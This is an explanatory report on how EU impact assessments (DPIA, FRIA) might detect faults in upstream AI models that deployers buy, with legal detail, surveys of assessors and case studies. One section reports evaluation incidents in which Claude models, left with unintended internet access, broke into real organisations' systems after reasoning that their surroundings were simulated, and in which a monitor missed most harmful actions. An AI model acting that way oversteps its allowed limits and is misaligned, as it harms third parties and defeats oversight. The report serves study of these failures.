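# Can deployers' impact assessments detect safety failures in upstream AI models?

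## Deployers, upstream models and impact assessments

An impact assessment is a written study of how a project is likely to affect people, made before the project goes ahead. Organisations that bring in artificial intelligence (AI) often have to write one, especially if they are public bodies or handle sensitive personal data. But the organisation writing the assessment has usually bought a product that runs on a model another company trained. The assessor will learn of a fault that training left in the model only if the supplier discloses it or somebody notices it from the outside.

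Suppose a city council in the EU buys an AI assistant for its housing office. A model developer trained the underlying language model. A software company rents access to that model, adds its own instructions and a tool that searches a customer's files, and sells the result. The council turns the assistant on, chooses which case files it can search and tells staff what they may use it for. When a tenant writes in about damp in a child's bedroom, the assistant summarises the file and drafts a reply, and a caseworker sends it, perhaps after reading it closely. The tenant had no say in any of this and may not know that a model was involved. The council is the deployer, the software company is its supplier, and the model is upstream of both.

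If the reply gives the tenant 14 days to appeal when the rule is 28, the council may have uploaded an old policy, the search tool may have retrieved the wrong page, or the model may have made up the number despite being given the right page. Only the last is a fault in the model, but the reply looks the same in all three cases.

EU law has two sets of names for these parties. Under data protection law, the council is the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the personal data. The software company is normally its processor, and the model developer may be a sub-processor behind it. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, a provider develops a system or model and markets it under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) distinguish model providers from system providers. They argue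 that AI agents, which take actions towards a goal with little human supervision, widen the gaps between what each party knows.

### From privacy to fundamental rights

The privacy impact assessment (PIA) is the oldest of the instruments. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024), a review of 45 publications, describes it as an offshoot of technology assessment, the study of a new technology's effects on society. PIAs originated mostly in English-speaking countries, and their use grew from the mid-1990s. The review uses privacy scholar David Wright's definition of a PIA as a method of assessing a project's effects on privacy and working with the people concerned to avoid or reduce the bad ones. In Wright's account, a PIA starts as early as possible and continues after the project is running.

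There has never been a single method for privacy impact assessments (PIAs). New Zealand, Germany, France and Australia each have a well-known method, there is an international standard, and some industries, such as smart electricity grids, have their own versions. Some are short questionnaires and others are full risk analyses. Iwaya and colleagues point out that before 2016, these methods mostly used their own criteria for what to assess.

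The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), made privacy impact assessment (PIA) a legal duty for risky uses of personal data and called it a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The DPIA was partly a new name for the PIA, and European regulators referred readers to existing PIA methods in their guidance on DPIAs. But the law set a minimum content for the assessment and widened its subject from privacy to people's "rights and freedoms", which covers discrimination, for example.

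Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires only some deployers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The requirement depends on the AI system rather than the data, so a system that processes no personal data could still need one.

| | PIA | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Regulators' guidance, standards, some national laws | GDPR, Article 35 | AI Act, Article 27 |
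| Trigger | A project that may affect privacy | A use of personal data likely to bring high risk | First use of certain high-risk AI systems |
| Who writes it | The organisation behind the project | The controller | Public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| Subject | Effects on privacy | The planned processing and its risks to rights and freedoms | Effects of the system's use on fundamental rights |
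| Who receives it | Varies | The regulator, if high risk remains or national law requires it | The market surveillance authority, with narrow exceptions |

### The steps of a DPIA

Article 35 specifies what the finished document must contain but leaves the method open. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, has drafted a form that shows the steps in more detail, the *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). The EDPB (2026) took comments on it until 9 June and wants national regulators to adopt the final version or make their own forms compatible with it. Organisations can use any method they like, and the form is for recording the minimum that they should always write down.

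The first step is to check whether the project needs a DPIA. Article 35 always requires one for extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly serious decisions, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National regulators publish lists of further cases. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a Commission proposal of November 2025 would replace these with a single EU list. The EDPB's form adds nine warning signs, and the council would tick at least the three for new technology, vulnerable people and large-scale data. One assessment can cover a set of similar operations with similar risks, so the council need not write a new one for every team in the housing office.

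The assessor then describes what data will be processed and why, whom the data concern, and who handles them from collection to deletion. The model first comes up at this step. The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment Explainer* (2026) lists "APIs and models" among the assets to record, between business software and personnel (an API is the interface one program uses to call another).

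The council next assesses necessity and proportionality. It has to show that the assistant achieves its purpose and that a less intrusive option would not, with evidence such as the alternatives it considered. For example, searching only the open case file might work as well as searching every case file. The council then weighs the assistant's benefits against its effects on tenants.

The form splits risks into two groups. According to the EDPB's explainer, some exist "even if everything works exactly as designed", such as the risks of a plan to keep tenants' health details for ten years. Others come from accidents, attacks and malfunctions. An assessor could enter the risk of a model making up appeal deadlines in this second group, if they thought of it. But the form's instructions for this group name only three threats as a minimum, all about data security: illegitimate access, unwanted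 changes and disappearance.

For each risk, the council lists measures, records whether they are planned, partly in place or working, and judges what risk remains. It asks its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and where appropriate asks tenants or their representatives for their views. A responsible official signs the document. The form has four possible outcomes: reject the project, consult the regulator, approve, or approve on conditions. Once the assistant is running, the council must review the assessment where necessary, and at least when the risk changes.

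### Scoring a risk and consulting the regulator

Neither the GDPR nor the EDPB's form lays down a formula for risk. Assessors commonly rate likelihood and severity on scales of two to five levels, and many multiply the two ratings. Say the council rates each from 1 to 4 and treats a product of 8 or more as high. It worries that the assistant will copy one tenant's medical details into a letter to another. Staff call that likely (3) and very severe (4):

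risk = likelihood × severity = 3 × 4 = 12

The council then limits the search tool to the open case file and has a caseworker read every letter. Staff now put the likelihood at 1. The severity stays at 4 because a leak would hurt the tenant just as much. The residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, is 1 × 4 = 4.

Multiplying likelihood by severity can give a rare but serious harm the same score as a trivial annoyance that happens every day (1 × 4 = 4 × 1). A footnote in the EDPB's form addresses this by letting the assessor treat a risk as unacceptable, however unlikely it is, when the harm could be extremely serious.

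The likelihood rating is the less reliable number when the risk is a fault in a model. The council can work out from its own records how often staff send a letter to the wrong address, but it has no such record for a model it has never used. Both the 3 and the 1 are therefore guesses unless somebody has tried out the assistant. The assessor explains in the form's method section what the levels mean and which risks are acceptable, but no field requires a trial of the system to support a rating.

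The same guess helps determine whether an outsider looks at the assessment. Under Article 36, the council must consult the data protection regulator before it starts processing if the DPIA shows a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller". Read literally, that could mean the score of 12, before safeguards. The EDPB, in its form, and Iwaya and colleagues both take it to mean risk that the controller cannot reduce enough. On that reading, the council can approve its own assessment with a residual score of 4, unless national law requires consultation anyway, as it may for tasks in the public interest.

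When a case does reach the regulator, the council hands over the DPIA along with the purposes and means of the processing, the safeguards and, where relevant, who is responsible for what. The regulator has up to eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law. It can add six weeks for a complex case and suspend the deadline while it waits for information. It can also use its enforcement powers, which include banning the processing.

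### What the law requires in December 2026

GDPR Articles 35 and 36 have applied since May 2018. The AI Act's main duties for deployers of high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, education or access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Omnibus's formal title, attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on the standards being ready, but Parliament and the Council of the EU insisted on fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas recounts in *Digital Omnibus on AI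 has been published* (2026).

The rules mostly don't apply to systems already in use before those dates unless their design changes significantly. But suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A council that launches such a system in mid-2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore wait three years to comply. All this assumes that the assistant is high-risk, which it probably is if it helps decide who qualifies for housing benefit, but probably isn't if it only drafts letters.

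Once the rules start, *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, will require deployers of high-risk systems to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use, and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it;
- make sure that input data are relevant and representative, so far as they control the data;
- monitor the system on the basis of those instructions, and keep its logs for at least six months if they control them;
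- suspend use and alert the provider or distributor and the authorities if they have reason to think that even use by the book may present a risk;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- use the information that the provider must supply when they write a DPIA.

Public authorities must also check that the system is in an EU register, and employers must tell workers before they use one at work.

Article 27 adds the FRIA, in which the deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, the period and frequency of use, the groups of people likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, and how humans will oversee the system. The deployer also describes what it will do if those risks materialise, including how people can complain. Public bodies and private bodies that provide public services must complete a FRIA for nearly all the high-risk uses on the Act's list, with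 critical infrastructure the main exception, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives housing, healthcare and education as areas where private bodies may provide public services. In similar cases a deployer can rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider.

The Omnibus did not change Article 26 and made Article 27 a little lighter. A deployer can now copy parts of its DPIA into the FRIA or refer to them, and the Commission's AI Office is to supply a questionnaire that allows for this. Every deployer, whether or not its system is high-risk, already has a smaller duty to take measures that support "AI literacy" among staff. The Omnibus also softened this duty, which does not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

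### Where testing fits in

All of these instruments are for assessing a particular use. A DPIA concerns "the envisaged processing operations", and a FRIA concerns the effects that using a system may produce. The model is assessed as a component, and the deployer knows about it mostly from the supplier's documentation. Two of the FRIA's six items expressly refer the deployer to the provider's information or instructions.

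Neither the four articles nor the EDPB's form expressly requires the deployer to test how a model behaves. Test results could serve as the evidence of effectiveness that the necessity step calls for, and they could go in the form under data quality thresholds or measures that support accuracy. Under the EDPB's explainer, a safeguard counts as "implemented" only when there is evidence that it works as intended, but if the safeguard is a caseworker who reads the letters, that evidence is about the caseworker rather than the model. A regulator whom the council consults can ask for any further information, including test results. Article 26 monitoring might also reveal a fault, but only after tenants have started to receive the letters.

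A council could fill in every field of an impact assessment without testing the assistant, and the result might look as complete as an assessment from a careful council that ran five hundred old enquiries through the assistant and reported what came out.

The AI Act also assumes, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, that one can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party's role is clear. They think these assumptions may be workable for many conventional systems but brittle for agents. An assistant that drafts letters for a caseworker fits them fairly well, much better than one that books repairs and changes tenancy records by itself.

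Outside the EU, the US E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to complete a privacy impact assessment before building or buying systems that handle information about identifiable people. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before an automated decision system goes live. M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, explicitly told US agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment as well as assess its impact. Where agencies cannot inspect a vendor's model, it told them to use other methods, such as querying the service and observing the outputs.

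## What a model-level safety failure is, and what detecting one requires

When the assistant gives a tenant the wrong appeal deadline, the cause matters because the council can delete an old policy document but cannot retrain a model.

A model-level safety failure is harmful or unintended behaviour caused by the model's training or weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its output) rather than by the deployer's documents, settings or use. Checking whether the model is the cause means changing one thing at a time and seeing when the failure goes away.

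### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the council runs 200 old enquiries about appeals through the assistant, and 12 of the drafts give the wrong deadline. It then switches the assistant to another company's model without changing the rest of the set-up (the documents, instructions, search tool and any filters). Next, it restores the original model and corrects the set-up by deleting the old policy and making sure the search tool finds the right page. Finally, it uses the other company's model with the corrected set-up. The invented numbers below show how many of the 200 drafts would be wrong in three simple cases.

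| Where the fault lies | Nothing changed | Other model | Corrected set-up | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Model | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Model and set-up together | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one good letter after a change to the set-up proves little. The council has to compare the number of letters with errors before and after the change. The change also has to fix something that was wrong with the set-up. The council could reduce the errors to zero by forbidding the assistant to mention dates, but that would only hide the model's fault.

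*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that does something like this with real customers. Keeta, a food-delivery business owned by Meituan, wanted to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in customer service with a smaller model of its own. An outside AI model inspects the new model's conversations around the clock. When it confirms a failure, it replays the conversation where feasible, varying the model, the written policy and prompt, and the tools separately. The failure is attributed to the model only if the error recurs with the same context and working tools. If a tool went wrong first, the case goes to tool repair even when the model made mistakes later, because those later decisions were based on bad data. Some cases are labelled "multi-cause or unknown".

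Keeta also compared models on a fixed set of simulated cases. Inspectors confirmed failures in 4.60% of GPT-5.4's conversations and 1.97% of those from the final version of Keeta's in-house model, so a good part of GPT-5.4's failure rate depended on the model. This doesn't make GPT-5.4 defective, because Keeta had trained its own model for this job, and a model that fits a task less well will make more mistakes at it. Swapping models shows that a failure depends on the model, but someone still has to judge whether the behaviour is a safety fault.

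Most deployers can do only half of the test. The council can correct its own documents, but it usually can't change the model in the software company's product. To test a different model, it needs the supplier's help or a rival product for comparison.

### Failures with more than one cause

In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders read a false claim online that he was a convicted sex offender. A Google AI search summary had blended his biography with another man's, according to a Globe and Mail report in the AI Incident Database. The false content came from articles about a man with the same last name, the Lethbridge Herald (2025) reported, and Google apologised. MacIsaac sued for defamation and ended the lawsuit in August 2026 (The Canadian Press, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit*,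 2026).

This would not have happened if the search had returned only pages about the fiddler, if the model had distinguished between the two men, or if a filter had held back claims about people's criminal records. The case belongs in the bottom row of the table, where fixing any one part is enough and no single part is the cause. Google ran the whole service, but in a council's product the search tool, the filter and the model may belong to three companies. False personal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that searches an organisation's own files, raises the same difficulty.

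The causes of a safety failure can be hard to separate, as experiments on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) show. A RAG system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that one model, Llama-3-8B, gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 7.9% of the time with documents that were themselves safe. A model that passes a safety test on its own can therefore still fail when combined with harmless documents.

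*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions with no documents, with random harmless documents, with documents on the same topic as the question, and with a document containing the answer. All five models gave harmful answers most often when a document contained the answer, and less often with random documents than with none. With documents that were only on topic, three models gave harmful answers about as often as they did with no documents, or less often, while Phi-4's rate rose slightly and Qwen-2.5's rose more clearly. A deployer therefore can't tell how on-topic documents will affect a model from results for the model alone.

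In an impact assessment, a joint failure should still count as partly the model's, because the person affected suffers the same harm and a different model would have prevented it.

### How failures look to a deployer

Some failures, such as fabrication, are common enough for ordinary staff to encounter and visible in a single output. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied AI transcription tools in social work, and *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly. Social Work Today reported that one social worker's tool "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had never talked about it. The social worker could spot the mistake because they knew what the client had said, but a caseworker who reads a summary instead of the file is much less likely to notice one.

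Biased error rates can be just as common, but detecting them requires counting errors. British police search about 19 million custody photos with a face-matching algorithm from the supplier Cognitec. An officer who gets a false match can't tell from it whether false matches are more common for some groups. The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test the algorithm. At a lower match setting, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

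The evidence here suggests that the bias came from the algorithm. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that testers found no significant demographic variation in an algorithm from another supplier, Idemia, across a range of settings. A newer version of Cognitec's algorithm might also have reduced the bias. The police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and Cognitec says in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that upgrades had "significantly minimized bias".

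A third kind of failure is visible only across many users, because each output looks fine alone. Social Work Today also describes a study of AI summaries of care records from an English local authority. Some models consistently played down women's health needs compared with men's, and summaries about men were much more likely to contain words like "disabled" and "complex". A social worker with thirty clients would probably never notice the pattern, and the council would notice only if it compared summaries across its whole caseload.

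The remaining failures are rare or appear only under conditions that a test may not reproduce. Incidents at a model developer in 2026 illustrate both kinds.

### Rare and conditional failures in long tasks

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each test had a fictional target, and the instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, without the safeguards Anthropic includes in its products.

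Anthropic identified two faults, "biased reasoning" and recklessness in pursuit of the task. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Here, the model treated signs of the real internet as part of a simulation.

A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, but most of those transcripts came from quite different tasks, so the result can't be used as a failure rate. A better figure comes from training, where the model Claude Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated in about 0.025% of episodes, or one in 4,000. A council that ran 500 trial enquiries would probably not see a fault that rare.

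But when Anthropic recreated the conditions of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. A fault can be very rare across a model's work as a whole and still occur in most runs of one unusual situation. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning, and they had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

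The cause of the incidents was also hard to identify, even for the company that trained the models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, treated them as closer to operational failures. Researchers then restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and edited the evidence they saw, which changed the set-up while holding the model fixed. Mythos 5 carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Two newer models took harmful actions in about 30% of runs of the same recreated scenario. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned, though it still thought that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. It found no single root cause in training.

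Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Drafting letters about damp is very different from a 34-hour hacking exercise, but an agent's work is more similar to it when the agent goes through a repairs backlog overnight with access to contractors' systems.

### Predicting, observing, tracing and fixing

To say that an assessment "caught" a failure can mean several things. For example, an assessor who writes "outputs may be inaccurate" has predicted a type of failure, though the statement is true of every language model.

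Observing a failure, the first step in detection, means seeing the wrong deadline and recognising that it is wrong. A tester who doesn't know the 28-day rule will read the letter and pass it. A model's own explanations can also mislead the observer. When Anthropic tried one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when researchers removed the monitored model's written reasoning and left the actions and their results.

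Tracing the failure to the model is even harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study of failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents passed work to each other. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Some failures have no decisive step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions. A single assistant that drafts letters should be easier to diagnose.

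Finally, an assessment might get the failure fixed or avoided, which doesn't always require tracing it. Essex Police paused its live face-recognition cameras after a study found racial bias, as Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports. One possible cause was too much training on Black people's faces, and experts thought different settings might solve the problem. A separate NPL study of the same technology had found a difference between groups that was not statistically significant. The force could switch off the cameras without settling any of these questions. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which proposes a way for hospitals to review AI failures, lists other remedies a deployer can apply itself, such as extra verification steps or a ban on some uses.

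Tracing a failure to its source matters most when another company has to act. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which a deployer can blame the upstream provider while the provider blames the way the deployer integrated the model. A council has a much better chance of getting its supplier to act if it can show that the model gives the same wrong deadline even with the right page in its input.

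### Five conditions

An impact assessment that is going to protect anyone from a fault in an upstream model has to observe the fault while there is still time to act, and somebody then has to act. That comes down to five conditions:

1. **The assessment happens in time and looks at model behaviour.** A council that starts its assessment after signing a five-year contract has fewer options, and one that looks only at data storage and access rights won't find a made-up deadline at any stage.
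2. **The supplier's information reveals the failure.** For example, the developer might publish how often the model contradicts a document that it has just been given.
3. **Or the deployer's own tests reveal it.** The council might run old enquiries through the assistant and compare the drafts with the letters that staff actually sent.
4. **The model assessed is the model in use.** A test in January says little about March if the developer has changed the model in between, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025.
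5. **The finding changes a decision.** The council could delay the launch, narrow the use, add a check that works, or buy something else.

Detection requires the first, fourth and fifth conditions, plus either the second or the third. If each of these four requirements were met 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be met only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). In practice they are unlikely to be independent, since an organisation that tests carefully probably also checks which model version it is running.

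The police face search met some of these conditions but not others. According to the official *Summary* (2025) of the results, the government upgraded the algorithm in 2021 and commissioned the tests in late 2023, so police had been using it for about two years by then. The laboratory tested the version that police used and found the bias.

Police chiefs learned of the results in September 2024 and raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The change also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later. Under the counterfactual test, the higher threshold was a workaround for a fault in the algorithm, and the police gave it up because it lost them too many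 leads. The government has since bought a replacement algorithm.

The impact assessments came late. The police chiefs' council updated its own in response to the test results. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator sooner. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO now asks every force to test routinely for bias, including bias from the technology's design or training data.

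### Are deployers the right people to look?

The best argument for relying on deployers is that they know what a failure looks like in their own setting. A model developer doesn't know that the appeal period is 28 days, or that damp in a child's bedroom should move a case up the queue. The council has caseworkers who know both, years of old letters to compare with the drafts, and tenants it can ask.

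Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) make this case for fairness in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. They think researchers still understand little about how training choices lead to unfair results, so better training data alone won't be enough to prevent them. A speech recogniser that does worse on some dialects causes different harm in a dictation app than when its errors enter a court record. Raman and colleagues therefore call deployers "uniquely positioned" to reveal such risks through local evaluation and continued monitoring. They still want developers to assess general social biases as a starting point for everyone downstream. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a model developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once its model is connected to particular tools in a particular organisation.

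One argument against relying on deployers' assessments to detect upstream failures is that deployers can't see some of the risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may not know about a risk that came from upstream. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not know that they created the risk. Or the risk may come from a combination of several companies' technology and appear only in use. Better disclosure would help with the first problem but not much with the other two.

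Deployers also differ in the resources they have for detecting failures. Keeta has an AI team and a continuous automated inspection system. In social work, current approaches to evaluating transcription tools are "limited and light-touch", according to the Ada Lovelace Institute report covered in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, are more reliably fixed once in the model than by every downstream company separately. Anthropic could examine the training data and the inside of the model and still missed a serious fault before release, so it would be unreasonable to expect a housing office to find it.

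Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that supports both sides. Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its own offices, where an improved version did much better than the first. The same system then ran a shop at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This supports the argument for deployers, because the new setting exposed weaknesses that the developer's own trial had not. But the newspaper learned about them by running the shop, after an impact assessment is supposed to be finished.

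Deployers can detect some failures more easily than others. A council is probably better placed than anyone to find wrong appeal deadlines, because these errors are frequent and the council knows the correct deadlines. Its local knowledge helps very little with a fault that appears once in 4,000 tasks, or only after ten hours of unsupervised work, unless someone upstream tells it where to look.

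## How assessments are carried out and how good they are

The first of the five conditions is that the assessment is done in time and covers how the model behaves. Researchers have checked whether real assessments meet this condition by interviewing and surveying the people who write them, and regulators have done so by reading the finished documents.

There isn't much research of either kind. Iwaya and colleagues searched for everything published on PIAs in practice up to November 2023. From 746 search results, they kept 45 publications, 30 of which reported primary research. Only four of those used a survey, and the reviewers considered only one of the four samples representative. In that survey, 17 of the EU's 27 national data protection regulators responded with their opinions. Most of the interview and case studies don't explain how the researchers analysed their material. The studies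 also contradict each other on basic questions, including whether PIAs work.

Two newer studies give a more detailed picture of how people do this work, though both are small.

### Who writes an assessment

For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries for about an hour each in early 2025. The interviewees included lawyers, consultants, engineers and data protection officers with between 4 and 29 years of experience, and 19 of them worked in Europe. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and those contacts' recommendations, and do not claim that the results hold for the whole profession. Interviewees may also have described their own work too favourably. Two of the three researchers also worked on the earlier review, so the two publications are not fully independent.

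Fourteen of the 26 use methods they developed themselves. This may suit organisations that face different risks, such as a hospital and a games company, but it makes assessments hard to compare across organisations. Of the 24 people who discussed how thorough assessments are, 11 described their own approach as detailed, while half said they used or had seen a lightweight version. Some of those who had seen one thought it was close to box-ticking.

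Five of the 26 interviewees said that organisations mostly treat the assessment as an afterthought. One of them pointed out that a late start makes things "more difficult to change". The interviews don't establish how common late starts are, but Iwaya and colleagues found the same complaint in older studies, where assessors arrived after the organisation had fixed the design and spent most of the money.

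Some assessments also have only one author. A consultant in Lithuania said that "in 99% of the cases" an organisation gives its data protection duties to a single person. A privacy engineer in the United States described one person from the business side filling in the form and occasionally asking another team for a fact. If that person misunderstands the product, wrong answers on the screening form can make a risky project look harmless, and there may be no full assessment.

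The second study, *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026), found larger teams. It analysed 29 responses to an anonymous online survey, held in March 2025, of people who had taken part in DPIAs. Thirteen reported teams of two to four people, ten reported five to seven, and six reported larger ones. More than four-fifths of the teams included an IT expert, a data protection officer and a specialist in the work the system was for.

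Differences between the two samples probably explain most of the gap. Eighteen of the 29 respondents worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and Hansen and colleagues think that people who answer a DPIA survey are probably more involved in the subject than most. The Lithuanian consultant was describing clients, many of which may be small. A small town might have one person working on its DPIA, compared with five in a large city's housing department.

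The supplier is rarely on the assessment team, whatever the team's size. Only four of the 29 respondents said that their teams included an external processor, which is the software company's role for the council. Twenty-five said that they ask processors for information, and 20 ask for a list of risks and safeguards. But ten don't involve outside parties at any stage of the assessment, and only 11 involve them in describing the processing, the step where the model first comes up. Only five of the 29 teams included someone to represent the people affected, and 11 of Wairimu and colleagues' interviewees said that they rarely or never involve those people.

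Almost everyone in the survey works from a text template, and 16 of the 29 use a tool or template that their own organisation made. Two use specialised DPIA software, and one uses AI.

### How assessors look for risks

Assessors' methods for finding risks matter more for an upstream model than the size of the team, because a larger team will learn no more about the assistant's answers if nobody tries it.

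Half of the 22 interviewees who explained how they identify risks said they rely on brainstorming, discussion and their own experience. Seven start from possible harms to people, and one of these seven uses a published classification of privacy harms. Five go through the principles of data protection law one at a time, asking, for example, whether the project collects more data than it needs.

Hansen and colleagues' respondents gave similar answers. Around two-thirds use a risk management framework, and similar shares use an internal list of risks or advice from colleagues. Sixteen hold discussions and 11 use threat modelling, a structured way of working out what could go wrong and who might cause it. The questionnaire didn't offer "trying out the system" as an answer, so the survey can't show how many people do it. Respondents could have described it under "Other", but the answer given there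 was something like an external guideline.

Someone can use all these methods without opening the product. The methods are good for producing categories of risk, but someone has to read this assistant's letters to learn that 12 out of 200 give the wrong deadline.

One interviewee, a data governance manager in Brazil, described a method closer to what the council needs. The manager's organisation tests its AI systems with a red team, which tries to make a system fail, and a blue team, which defends it. The teams look for risks to people's fundamental rights and develop safeguards. Assessors can therefore include this kind of testing in their work, even if most of the methods that the two studies describe are paper exercises.

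Assessors also can't easily tell whether they have done a good job. Wairimu and colleagues asked their 26 interviewees how they decide that an assessment is good enough, and 12 had no explicit criterion. Nine check whether it identifies risks and matches them with safeguards, and nine check whether it is complete, "if it's answering all your questions", as one put it. The American privacy engineer said that without testing, an assessor can hardly tell "how accurate the responses are", and that many privacy teams have nobody with auditing skills.

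The engineer was talking about what staff write on the form, such as how long the company keeps its data. Somebody in the organisation usually knows the right answer, and an auditor can find that person. But there may be nobody in the organisation who knows about a fault in an upstream model. If the caseworkers haven't used the assistant yet, the council's data protection officer could interview all of them and still learn nothing about the made-up deadlines.

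Survey respondents were still fairly happy with their own work. Seven rated the results of their DPIAs as very good, ten as good, 11 as acceptable and one as poor. Asked for up to three of their biggest difficulties, 23 chose the complexity of the data processing and 17 chose lack of time, but only five chose identifying risks. Identifying risks may really be easier, but assessors who never find out what they missed would give the same answer, so these answers are poor evidence of whether DPIAs detect faults in a model.

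In 2018 and 2019, a German research project ran trial DPIAs with twelve organisations, including start-ups, large companies and two city administrations, on data processing that they actually carried out. According to Iwaya and colleagues, the preparation revealed that the people in charge had incomplete knowledge. They overlooked situations outside normal operation, such as law enforcement getting access to the data, and treated risks to their own employees as a low priority. Hansen and colleagues report that team members also had trouble communicating and that the process took a lot of resources.

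The trials also showed that people who knew the daily work were valuable, even if they knew little about data protection. For the housing assistant, such a person would be a caseworker. A lawyer who reads a draft letter will check whether it reveals too much about the tenant, but a caseworker is more likely to question the number 14.

Only five of the 26 interviewees had done a FRIA, the newer kind of assessment. Another 16 had not done one or didn't know what it was, and five didn't say. This is unsurprising, since the interviews took place more than two years before the duty is due to begin, but it leaves almost no record of FRIAs to judge. One of the five who had done one said that "there is no accepted methodology". Eight interviewees talked about combining FRIAs with DPIAs, partly to save time and money. If organisations do that, FRIAs will probably be done in much the same way as DPIAs.

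### What regulators found in finished assessments

Most DPIAs are never shared outside the organisation that wrote them. In Hansen and colleagues' survey, two of the 29 respondents publish theirs and 12 share them with outside parties on request. The best evidence on finished DPIAs comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates the EU's own institutions. The EDPS can ask these institutions for their files and has carried out two surveys. The institutions follow a separate regulation, but its DPIA rules closely match the GDPR's.

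About 40 institutions replied to the first survey and sent in 17 completed DPIAs. The EDPS (2020) found that these ranged from 5 to 55 pages, with an average of just over 16, and considered five pages too few for a meaningful analysis. It also reviewed the short screening forms institutions use to decide whether they need a DPIA, including one that had "no" ticked in every box and nothing else written on it.

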